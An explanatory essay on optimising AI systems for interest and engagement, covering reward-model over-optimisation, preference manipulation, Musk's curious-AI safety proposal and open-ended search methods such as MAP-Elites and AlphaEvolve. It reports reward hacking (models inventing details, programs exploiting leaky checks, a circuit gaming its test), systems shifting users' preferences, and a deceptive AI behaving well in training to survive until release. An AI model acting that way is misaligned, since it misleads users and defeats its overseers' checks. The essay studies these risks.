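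Optimising an interest score can make outputs worse if worth and appeal compete for the same effort. For example, time spent polishing a headline can't be spent checking the claim beneath it. Suppose limited effort constrains worth (w) and appeal (a) so that w² + a² = 1, and the score counts appeal double, as w + 2a. The highest possible score is then about 2.24, with w at about 0.45 and a at about 0.89. An output with the most possible worth, w = 1, would have no appeal and would score only 1.

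Training could look successful for a long time before worth began to fall. A system that starts well inside the limit, at w = 0.3 and a = 0, can improve worth and appeal together. If each step raises the score as fast as possible, worth rises to about 0.67 by the time the system reaches the limit, then falls to 0.45 as the system trades worth for appeal. The score rises throughout, but the final stage adds only 4 per cent of the total gain while removing a third of the worth.

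A few outputs with extreme appeal can also spoil the selection, even without any competition for effort. If one output in 1,000 in the first example were a rumour with 20 extra points of appeal, any such rumour would beat every ordinary output, whatever its worth. The winner's worth would then average about 1.6 if the system chose among 100 outputs but only about 1.0 among 1,000, because the larger batch has a 63 per cent chance of containing a rumour.

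Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that demanding ever higher scores eventually yields outputs with no more worth than randomly chosen ones if appeal is independent of worth and has a sufficiently heavy tail. If the tail is instead light enough, expected worth keeps growing as long as better outputs exist. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that with some heavy tails the score can become negatively correlated with the goal.

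Kwa and colleagues found that one reward model's scores for text written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. This is mildly reassuring about reward models of that kind, although appeal and worth are probably not independent in practice. Attention from a live audience could have a heavier tail, since people tend to look at what is already popular.

### Over-optimisation in practice

Measuring over-optimisation requires a measure of worth to compare with the score, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human judgement. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, the proxies, learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy. At first the large model's scores rose along with the proxy's, but later they fell while the proxy's kept rising. When the language model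 wrote n responses and the proxy picked the best, the gain according to the large model followed the formula

gain = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants for each proxy, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected responses have moved from what the model would normally write. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and then shrinks. Independent bell-curve noise cannot produce such a fall, as the researchers point out, so something more like the competition for effort or the heavy tail must have been at work.

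More recent experiments show what the extra score consists of. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models from the Qwen and Llama families against a proxy from each family. They used the average of two larger reward models as their measure of quality, and calculated the unearned share of each model's gain as

unearned share = 1 − (gain in quality / gain in proxy score)

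They also asked the models factual questions, and questions about studies, towns and novels that do not exist.

| Model | Unearned share of gain | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before this training | – | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen trained on the Qwen proxy | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen trained on the Llama proxy | 43% | 67% | 17% |
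| Llama before this training | – | 21% | 95% |
| Llama trained on the Qwen proxy | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama trained on the Llama proxy | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy scored confident detail highly, so models trained on it invented details almost every time, up from most of the time before training. The Llama proxy scored the appearance of diligence highly, and models trained on it mostly explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Both proxies were trained on the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on new ones, so a developer could not have predicted these opposite habits from accuracy alone.

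The proxies neither penalised nor rewarded agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and the models did not become more likely to do it. In this experiment, training amplified the kinds of appeal that raised the score and left other faults much as they were. Quality also levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Most of the later training was wasted rather than harmful, at least as measured by the two larger reward models, which may also miss some faults.

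A reward model can reward quite arbitrary features of a response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

Collecting more human comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

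√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among independent draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, much like the first example above.

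A developer can also keep updating the reward model with fresh human feedback, as Zhang and colleagues suggested for OMNI's judge. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last. Fresh feedback corrects the model's errors about what people like, but what they like can still differ from what is good for them. Retraining also makes the score follow any change in their tastes.

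### Attention without benefit

That difference would matter even to a company that cared only about its users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform that wants to benefit people but can observe only how long they stay. Each person has a deliberate side, which knows what it wants from a visit, and an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. After each item, the deliberate side remains interested with probability q. An item catches the impulsive side with probability p, in which case the person moves on to the next item without stopping to think. The researchers call p "moreishness", the quality that makes people keep eating potato crisps.

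An item is worth v on average while the deliberate side is interested and nothing afterwards, and it always costs the person W in lost time. The averages for a visit are

- items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, changes to the content would have these effects:

| Content | q | p | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
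| Holds the person's considered interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0, because the person stays away | 0 |

An average visit of ten items can therefore leave people much better off or no better off, and the platform cannot tell which from the length of the visit. If the platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises attention is the one at which people gain nothing. Increasing moreishness further makes them quit abruptly, even though every earlier change had seemed to work.

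Moreishness is not always bad, because content that draws people in can also be more valuable to them. Suppose v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The net benefit then grows from 5 to about 6.5 as p reaches 0.55, so attention and net benefit increase together at first. But attention peaks when p is about 0.9, and by then the net benefit has fallen to zero.

### Changing the audience

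People's tastes stay fixed in that model. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens if the system can change them. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want to. The first exposure gives the system a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it, and each later one gives +100 because he now wants to see them. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does better by changing Bob's tastes than by leaving him alone.

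A system can learn to change people's preferences without having that as an explicit goal. Engagement rewards usually record each reaction as it happens, whatever the person's preferences are by then, so a system trained to maximise the total can raise it by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a system can change somebody's preferences once and permanently. They prove that if the changed person would yield a higher average reward in the long run, changing them is the best strategy for any system that plans far enough ahead, because any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain continues indefinitely.

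Training a system to look only one step ahead removes that incentive but can create others, such as an incentive to recommend clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less. A system that counted those later losses would avoid clickbait. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that look further ahead.

Another option is to keep judging outputs by the person's original preferences, which would protect Bob but could also lock people into views they might otherwise outgrow. For example, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user endorsed on the first day. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing.

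The mathematics also does not distinguish good influence from bad. A system that taught Bob to love a subject he had found tedious could produce the same pattern of rewards, with a poor reaction at first and good ones later. A change in taste is therefore not enough to show engagement exploitation, and someone has to judge whether the change was good for the person.

### Four conditions for drift

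These mechanisms suggest that a system trained on an interest score is likely to drift towards engagement exploitation when four conditions hold together:

1. Human reactions feed the score.
2. The system's outputs reach the people who react.
3. The system can influence those people, and their later reactions affect its score.
4. Nothing checks the outputs' worth.

The table applies the conditions to each source of an interest score in its simplest form, with no separate test of worth.

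| Source of the score | 1. Reactions feed it | 2. Outputs reach those people | 3. Influence affects later scores | 4. Worth unchecked | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | No | No | No | Yes | Wasted effort on noise or trivial variants |
| Frozen language-model judge | Only through old writing | No | No | Yes | Outputs that please the judge |
| Frozen model of past human choices | Yes, but only old reactions | Possibly | No | Yes | Outputs that imitate or exaggerate past successes |
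| Live reactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Engagement exploitation |

Only live reactions meet all four conditions. The conjecturers that filled their theorems with "or" clauses met only the last, and they produced bad practice problems. A frozen judge can favour outputs that people would not choose, especially among model-written problems, where judges agree less with people. But a system cannot raise a frozen judge's score by affecting those people.

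A frozen score can easily become a live one. If a developer refits a model of human choices every month, using reactions to the system's own outputs, the third condition starts to hold after a delay. Chai's reward model, trained on logs of its users' behaviour, already works much like this. Updating a judge with new ratings helps against over-optimisation, but it creates the same problem if the raters are also the system's regular audience. Paying separate raters who don't otherwise use the system would avoid most of this problem.

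A frozen score sometimes protects people because it predicts their reactions poorly. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a live test of a recommendation system whose training had improved some of its reward-model scores. Users' engagement did not change significantly, so the improvement apparently meant little to them. A second version, which limited training to cases where the reward model was more reliable, did raise engagement. This protection should weaken as reward models get better at predicting human reactions.

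### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have trained an open-ended system on live human interest and measured whether it drifted towards exploiting engagement. The claim that such a system could drift this way is therefore an inference, supported by experiments on reward models and chatbots.

Perhaps the closest precedent is DarwinTunes, described in Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*. A program bred short clips of sound, keeping 100 in each generation. Visitors to a website rated them from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", and the program combined the code of the top-rated clips to make new ones. When listeners later compared clips from different generations, appeal had risen quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. The researchers thought this was most likely because new clips differed too much from their parent clips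 to inherit what had made those pleasant. The experiment shows that live ratings can steer a program for thousands of generations, but it measured only how much people liked the clips, which may be most of what makes dance music worthwhile.

Companies already select generated material in a similar way. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes advertisements that a model generated with guidance from a predictor based on past results, and that were then selected in a live test. The best one attracted 45.1 per cent more engagement than the best advertisement made by a person. The test did not run over successive generations of advertisements, and engagement does not measure whether the advertisement benefited the people who saw it.

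*Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied how creative work by people, rather than AI systems, changes over many rounds. The 1,008 participants were arranged in chains, where they took turns to choose a small black-and-white picture, alter it and pass it on, trying to make pictures that later participants would choose. In half of the chains, participants also saw how often each picture had been chosen before. The pictures in those chains were less diverse and changed more slowly than in the others. Participants who saw the counts had 18 per cent higher odds of enlarging an existing feature and 16 per cent lower odds of turning the picture into something else.

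For roughly the first 48 of 60 rounds, other people also rated these pictures as less attractive and less creative. The gap narrowed or reversed towards the end, possibly because small changes are less likely to ruin a good picture. Success was also more unequal, as participants copied what was already popular. If a trained system's audience behaved this way, a few outputs could get far more attention than their worth explained, and strict selection works worst when that happens.

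*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) studied 130,882 images from Artbreeder, a website where people use AI to remix one another's pictures. During a competition, the images became simpler and converged on familiar themes such as steampunk scenes. More novel images received slightly more likes, so a preference for familiarity in the audience's likes doesn't explain the convergence, but people preferred to remix simpler and less novel images. The estimated changes over time were very small once the analysis accounted for the images that each remix started from. No AI was trained on the likes, and a system rewarded for them might even have produced more novel images than the site's users did.

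### Boredom as a brake

The Artbreeder result fits the best argument against drift, which is that people get bored. A trick that works once may work less well the tenth time, and a system trained on live reactions would then receive less reward for repeating it. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models this mathematically: each use of an option lowers its reward, and leaving it alone lets the reward recover. The best plan is then to order the options with their recovery in mind rather than repeat a single favourite.

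In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how a language model's appeal changes with repeated use. They altered the model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking, through humour, simulated emotion and claims about its own life. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were also more popular than the most intense one.

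Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though four weeks of use did not measurably improve their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less.

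Whether boredom restrains a system therefore depends on which reaction the system is rewarded for. If people rate how much they enjoyed each conversation, their ratings fall once they tire of a trick. If the score counts return visits, it can stay high after enjoyment fades, because people who feel attached keep coming back. Quitting is a stronger penalty, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model people quit only once a visit has become worse than not visiting at all.

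Boredom also limits an open-ended system less than an ordinary one, because repetition bores people and an open-ended system is built to avoid it. If listeners tire of one kind of alarming claim or cliffhanger, such a system is unusually well equipped to find another. It could then keep people interested for much longer than any single trick would, even if nothing it produced was worth their time.

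## Interest as the main goal of a powerful AI

A system rewarded for holding people's attention at least needs people to exist. Elon Musk has instead proposed a curious AI that would want humanity to survive because it found people interesting. He called this his best idea for AI safety in July 2023, when he launched the company xAI, and has repeated versions of it since.

### How Musk has put the idea

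In April 2023, Musk told Fox News that he planned an AI called TruthGPT, which would try to understand the universe. He thought it might be safe, as it would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (quoted in techyes). At xAI's launch he made the same claim about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He added that the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids together were probably less interesting than humanity (Fortune, 2023).

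Dezeen reported that Musk offered curiosity as an alternative to programming an AI with morality. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, quotes Musk's two objections to programming morality. The first is that somebody has to decide whose morality to use. The second is that an AI that has learned what good behaviour is has also learned its opposite, and might switch to it. This is called the "Waluigi" problem, after the evil counterpart of the video-game character Luigi.

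Musk's later statements differ in emphasis. In 2025, while a government adviser, he described xAI's goal as a "maximally truth seeking AI", according to PolitiQuote's *The goal with XAI is to have a maximally truth seeking AI*. Truth-seeking is not quite the same as curiosity, since an AI could answer every question honestly without wanting to ask any. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he named both as the most important thing for AI safety and said that such an AI would foster humanity. He also thought people were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of a podcast from October, he described human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution and said a curious AI would rather study it than a dead universe.

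By December 2026 Musk was no longer relying on curiosity alone. Another translated interview, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), reports that he wants people to instil values such as freedom of thought and speech in AI. He also praised a proposal that AI should maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. Somebody would have to choose those values, the difficulty he had hoped to avoid in 2023.

### From interesting to safe

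The original argument needs four premises:

1. Training can produce an AI whose main goal is to satisfy its curiosity about the universe.
2. Such an AI would find a universe with humanity more interesting than one without it.
3. It would therefore keep humanity in existence.
4. People would do well under an AI that kept them for this reason.

If all four are true, a maximally curious AI would be safe for humanity.

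Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that an AI maximising interest would compare humanity with everything else it could create, not only with rocks. Suppose it gave a lifeless Earth a score of 1, humanity 100, and some new form of life that it could design 1,000. The AI would replace humanity with the new form of life, even though humanity scored far higher than the lifeless Earth.

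Musk answers in the same podcast that replacing people would gain the AI very little. It would already have an enormous number of robots, and could make only slightly more with the resources people use. Destroying humanity would also lose all the information about how humanity might develop. If the extra robots added 1 to the AI's score and humanity added 100, the AI would keep humanity. This is a better argument than the comparison with rocks, because people would only have to be more interesting than whatever else the AI could make with their resources. But it assumes that the AI could make nothing better than copies of the robots it already has. Mowshowitz asks why it wouldn't make the robots different from one another, and an AI that was good at open-ended search might never run out of new things to make.

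He also points out that understanding something is a different goal from finding it interesting. An AI that aimed to predict humanity's future would find this easiest if humanity stopped changing.

### What a curious AI might do with people

Alexander argues that people would not be safe even if the AI did find them interesting. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he notes, but their research usually harms the flies. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. Its interest might also run out, just as researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments in which rats drown.

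Leaving society intact may not be an efficient way to study it. The AI could dissect a few thousand people and then run simulations only as detailed as its questions required. It might also care about the wrong part of us. If fingerprints turned out to be our most complex feature and our food culture a simple one, it might grow fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

Alexander admits that this is overdramatic, but the scenarios rest on the modest assumption that what an observer can learn from a subject is separate from how well the subject's life goes. Scientists who study people follow rules about consent that did not come from curiosity.

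Musk's own comparisons are milder. Huxiu reports that he said in the October podcast that a superintelligence would probably treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, keeping its distance and letting them get on with their lives. The Economist's interviewer reminded him that he had once expected people to become pet Labradors at best, and he replied that Labradors are pretty happy. But humans have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories, partly out of curiosity about them.

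### Many goals behind the same behaviour

Alexander's other objection is that developers could not reliably produce the kind of curiosity they wanted. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. An AI rewarded for acting curious might uncover lost Mayan cities, send probes to Neptune's moons and pass every test of curiosity, while having a goal its developers had never considered.

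Suppose there are 1,000 facts about the world and an AI knows 900 of them. Its goal might be to know as many facts as possible, or as large a share of them as possible. Discovering 50 more would raise its total to 950 and its share from 90 to 95 per cent, so it would explore under either goal and nobody could tell which one it had. Now suppose it becomes able to destroy everything except the objects that 100 of its known facts describe. That would cut its total to 100 but raise its share to 100 per cent, so it would have a reason to do this only if its goal was the larger share.

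The first three goals in the table are Alexander's. The last is learning progress.

| What the AI ends up wanting | Why it looks curious in training | What it might do to people later |
|---|---|---|
| Complete knowledge of the solar system | Exploring fills gaps in its knowledge | Destroy the solar system, since an empty one holds no unknown facts |
| To understand the things that already exist | It studies whatever it meets | Stop people having children, who would give it more to understand |
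| Complexity, measured by how much information a thing takes to describe | It prefers living things to rocks | Replace people with random noise, which takes even more information to describe |
| To improve its predictions as fast as possible | It keeps moving to subjects it can learn about | Neglect people, or clear them away, once it has little left to learn from them |

The random noise is the most realistic of these, because a noisy television has already distracted agents rewarded for prediction error. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would similarly give an extremely high score to something people would find very boring. Wang and colleagues' experiment also supports his broader point, since training with their two equally accurate reward models produced opposite habits. However, neither result shows what goals a powerful AI would have.

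Alexander acknowledges that every developer faces this problem, but he thinks curiosity makes it harder to solve. Companies can sell an AI as an office tool, see whether it follows orders, and fix what goes wrong before it becomes dangerous. It is less clear what they would learn about a curious AI's goals from its office work. Such an AI might also prefer studying insects to helping its developers with safety research.

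Alexander's strongest practical argument is that an obedient AI lets people correct their mistakes. Someone can order it to be curious, then order it to stop if it starts dissecting people, but they could not count on an AI whose main goal is curiosity to stop. He therefore recommends getting AIs to follow orders first and debating larger goals later.

He is unconvinced by the Waluigi problem. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to oppose Nazism, and in his experience it refused to praise Hitler rather than flipping to the opposite view. One chatbot in 2023 is weak evidence about later models. But he also argues that curiosity would not help even if the problem were real, because a curious AI could just as easily flip into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

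### Interested in people, or interesting to them

An AI that finds people interesting doesn't necessarily make anything that people find interesting. It could make discoveries about people that no person ever reads. A chatbot, in turn, could hold people's attention without being curious about them. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer, and the observer differs in these two cases. Musk's AI would be the observer, and people would be among the things it watched. With a social chatbot, the users are the observers, and they react to its replies.

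An AI that aims to entertain people and one that aims to satisfy its own curiosity would fail in different ways. The entertainer needs a living, attentive audience, which gives people some protection, although they could still be miserable. The curious AI needs only information, which it could get from people who were unhappy, unwilling or dead. A developer trying to build a curious AI could also build an entertainer by accident. If human raters scored how curious the AI seemed, it could earn reward by asking questions they found fascinating, whether or not it was trying to learn the answers.

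People can find a future interesting without thinking it good, as Musk has shown. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he thought AI would most likely be good for people, but that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't. A person can feel that way and still greatly prefer the good outcome, but a score for interest alone doesn't measure that preference.

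### Would a misaligned future at least be interesting?

Some people hope that if an AI with slightly wrong values replaced humanity, it might still build something that people would have found interesting. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, was asked whether such an AI might produce anything people would find amusing or cool, he answered that it would not.

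The argument for his view uses an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but early animals could not have that as a goal because they could not understand what a gene was. They evolved simpler drives instead, such as sexual pleasure, that had usually led to offspring. Training might likewise settle on the first simple goal that earns enough reward. Human values are complicated, so there would be far more simple goals that worked well in training than goals that nearly matched human values. On this view, training is extremely unlikely to produce even a near match.

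Critics reply that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately aim for a particular goal. Engineers who make one small mistake when sending a rover to Mars will probably miss by a little, not in a random direction. Even evolution, which has no foresight, produced many people who want children for their own sake, which is fairly close to what it selected for. It is also unclear whether training favours the simplest goal. The result may depend on which goals the system picks up early and how they affect its later learning.

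The comparison with Mars fails if the AI is deceptive. An AI that already had an unrelated goal could behave well in training in order to survive until release, so its good behaviour would not be evidence of how close the developers had come to giving it the goal they intended. One answer is that training may shape an AI's goals before it is clever enough to deceive anyone, but neither side can say how likely that is.

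Part of the disagreement is about what "interesting" means. A person might find giant structures around stars cool even if they weren't worth much. It seems quite easy for an AI to create a future that is interesting in this weak sense, since almost any goal would give it some reason to explore and build. That future might still be dull if the most efficient way to use a galaxy is to repeat one design everywhere. Other people mean something more demanding, such as a civilisation of happy AIs that carried on some of what humans valued. Yudkowsky's answer is more convincing for that kind of future than for one that is only spectacular.

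### Curiosity alongside other values

Alexander says he feels "deep affection" for Musk's plan and would admire an AI that aimed to understand the universe, but he objects to making that aim the whole safety strategy. One reason to include curiosity is that an AI with a fixed list of today's values could preserve today's moral mistakes. Some people once valued kindness and freedom but accepted slavery, until they noticed the contradiction. A curious AI would have a reason to look for such contradictions and to find out how its actions affected people.

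It would need other values to care about the answer. Wernher von Braun had to seek the truth about rockets to make them fly, and he built them for Nazi Germany. When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised examples like this, Musk replied that people trapped in a system do their physics within it. That may excuse some of the physicists, but Musk is still conceding that good physics can serve bad ends.

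An AI's behaviour also depends on how it combines its values. Suppose an experiment on unwilling people would score 10 for curiosity and −6 for harm. An AI that added the scores would run the experiment, because the total is 4. An AI that treated consent as a strict limit would reject it and could use curiosity to choose among the permitted experiments. Musk's newer goal of maximising freedom of action would need similar limits. An AI that counted choices, for example, could take away a few people's liberty and still raise the total by offering a billion people more flavours of ice cream.

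Musk could answer that obedience is no safer in the long run. If nobody can control an AI vastly more intelligent than humanity, Alexander's order to stop will eventually fail, and what happens to people will depend on the AI's values. This argument is the best reason to think about those values now, but it isn't a reason to prefer curiosity to kindness. It also assumes that somebody will build such an AI. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger's reply that people could instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

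Experiments could settle some of this. Researchers could train agents in simulated worlds where several definitions of curiosity reward the same behaviour, then move them to worlds where those definitions reward different behaviour. One test might let an agent erase whatever it had failed to understand. Another could let an agent learn about simulated creatures faster by harming them, to see whether curiosity alone ever protected them. A third could check whether an agent kept returning to creatures that went on changing, as Musk expects an AI to do with humanity.

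Such tests would provide much less evidence about whether a superintelligence would find people more interesting than anything it could replace them with, because no existing agent can make those replacements. No experiment could show whether a fascinating universe without people would be worth having.

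## Tying open-ended search to useful results

Worth is easier to test in most of today's systems than in a whole universe. Developers can check whether a program runs or a robot walks, for example. Such tests can keep a search from filling up with interesting but worthless results, but every test either takes computing time or prevents some discoveries.

### Discarding what fails a basic test

The least restrictive method is a minimal criterion, a basic test that an output must pass to stay in the search. Outputs get no extra credit for passing by a wide margin, so the search can still go in any direction. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) explains the idea with an experiment in which mazes and maze-solving programs evolve together. A program stays if it solves at least one of the current mazes, and a maze stays if at least one program solves it. This removes unsolvable mazes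 without anyone having to define a good maze.

*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) compared novelty search with and without a minimal criterion, using programs that design houses for a game. Under pure novelty search, the average quality score dropped after the first generation and stayed low, averaging 0.033. With a minimal criterion, quality rose slowly until about the 500th generation, but the houses were less unusual than those found by pure novelty search.

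A threshold that suits late generations may eliminate everything in early ones. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a threshold that starts at the lowest possible score and rises as the population's scores improve. Suppose the threshold is 10, the median robot scores 30, and the developer has set the threshold to move halfway towards the median at each update. It rises to 20, and stays there even if the next median is only 15.

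*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that evolves language models and tasks together and uses two such filters. The first removes models that write gibberish, since random characters occasionally match a correct answer. The second removes tasks that no current model can solve, which saves effort but also discards any task that is valuable because nobody can do it yet. Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety requirements into such criteria.

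A minimal criterion removes failures but not trivia. Every new arrangement of the silverware would pass.

### One winner in each cell

Quality-diversity search asks for more. It looks for the best example of each of many different kinds of thing. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple version called MAP-Elites. The developer chooses a measure of quality and a few features that should vary, and divides the features into a grid. The program then repeats three steps:

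1. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the occupant.
2. It measures the copy's features, which decide the copy's cell, and its quality.
3. It keeps the copy if the cell is empty or the copy is better than the occupant, which it then discards.

Suppose the program is designing robots and measures their quality by speed. The grid has four cells, one for each combination of short or tall and light or heavy. Robot A (short and light, speed 5) and robot B (short and heavy, speed 2) are already in the grid.

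| New robot | Copied from | Cell | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | Tall, light | 1 | Kept, because the cell is empty |
| D | A | Short, light | 4 | Discarded, because A is faster |
| E | B | Short, heavy | 3 | Replaces B |
| F | C | Short, light | 7 | Replaces A |

Robot C is the slowest, but it survives because no other robot is both tall and light, and its descendant F is the fastest.

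Selecting robots by the sum of their quality and novelty scores would produce different choices. Suppose robot G is tall, heavy and unable to move, so it scores 0 for quality, but it is unusual enough to score 6 for novelty. Robot E improves on a familiar design and scores 3 for quality and 0 for novelty. G would be chosen over E, by 6 points to 3. In MAP-Elites the two never compete, because they belong in different cells. G can fill its empty cell only until the search finds a tall, heavy robot that moves, and a minimal criterion could exclude G altogether.

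With the grid, the developer also doesn't have to decide how many points a feature is worth. In earlier work on soft robots, evolution rarely used a stiff material resembling bone. Giving robots bonus points for using it might have produced robots with far too much of it. If the amount of bone is one axis of the grid, the search finds the fastest robot for each amount.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns. Across 20 runs, it beat random sampling, ordinary evolution and an earlier quality-diversity method on all four of their measures, including the quality of the single best network, which was all that ordinary evolution selected for. They call the paper a preliminary draft and say its data may change.

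Somebody still has to choose the features. A grid based on the positions of forks would preserve the best example of every trivial arrangement. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of features. If each feature is divided into ten ranges, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. Mouret (2018) acknowledges in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations.

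A language model can supply the features, the quality score or both. For short stories, it could choose the cell by genre and ending and then rate the writing. People could help define the cells by saying which of two pictures looks more like a third, so that a model learns what they regard as different. But a learned quality score brings back a judge that the search can exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes a MAP-Elites search that fooled its judge. A judge that compared candidates was harder to fool. The grid offers little protection, since a trick that scores well in one cell may well do so in the others.

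### Running the program

For computer programs, the developer can often replace the judge with a direct test. Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. The models alter some of the better programs, the system automatically runs and scores the new versions, and the highest scorers become the basis for further changes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve keeps its programs varied with methods such as MAP-Elites.

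Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The researchers usually had it write search procedures rather than solutions. Each procedure ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score was the quality of the best object it found.

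Some results have proved useful outside the tests used in the search. Google Cloud reports that a scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a 30 per cent reduction in one kind of error in reading DNA.

Searches vary widely in cost and length. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound on one easy problem for a few dollars, using a cheap model. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, describes full experiments that need thousands of calls to a language model and can last several days.

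### When the test is wrong

A score from running a program is reliable only if the test is. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit "leaky" checks. For example, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, while the evaluator checks it only at certain points, so a function that dips below zero between those points gets a high score despite being invalid. Bäuerle and colleagues report programs that fooled the evaluation function by returning an unexpected type of data. The researchers gave users a second agent that looked for known tricks, but reward hacking remained common.

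Testing real objects does not remove the problem. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment that used an evolutionary algorithm to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly without oscillating properly. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals looked steady enough during the two-millisecond test.

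A gamed solution does more damage in an evolving population than it would alone, because its inflated score makes it more likely to be chosen as a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes. If the agent flags a candidate as a likely hack, the system bars it from having descendants. This adds an agent session for every passing candidate, and the inspecting agent can be wrong.

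### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a coding agent that modifies itself. The agent consists of a fixed language model and the code that gives it tools and a way of working. In each round, an agent from the archive uses its own test results to propose an improvement, then rewrites its code. The minimal criterion for adding the new agent to the archive is that it runs and can still edit code. Agents with higher scores and fewer descendants are more likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance.

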